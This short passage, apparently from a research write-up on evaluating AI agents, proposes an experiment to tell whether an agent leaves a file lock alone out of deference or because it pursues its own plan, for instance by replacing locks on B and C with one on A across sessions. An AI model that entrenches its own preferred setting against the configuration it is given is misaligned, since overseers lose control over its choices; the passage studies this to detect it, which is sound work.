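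An agent may leave the lock alone because it avoids changing files that someone else wrote, rather than because it accepts the lock. The researchers could check this by giving it a lock on A in some runs, on B in others and on C in the rest, and telling it each time that it may change the contract or delete the lock. If it keeps whichever lock it finds, it is probably deferring to the existing settings. If it replaces the locks on B and C with a lock on A, and does so again in new sessions with the options in a different order, that is better evidence that keeping A is its own plan.
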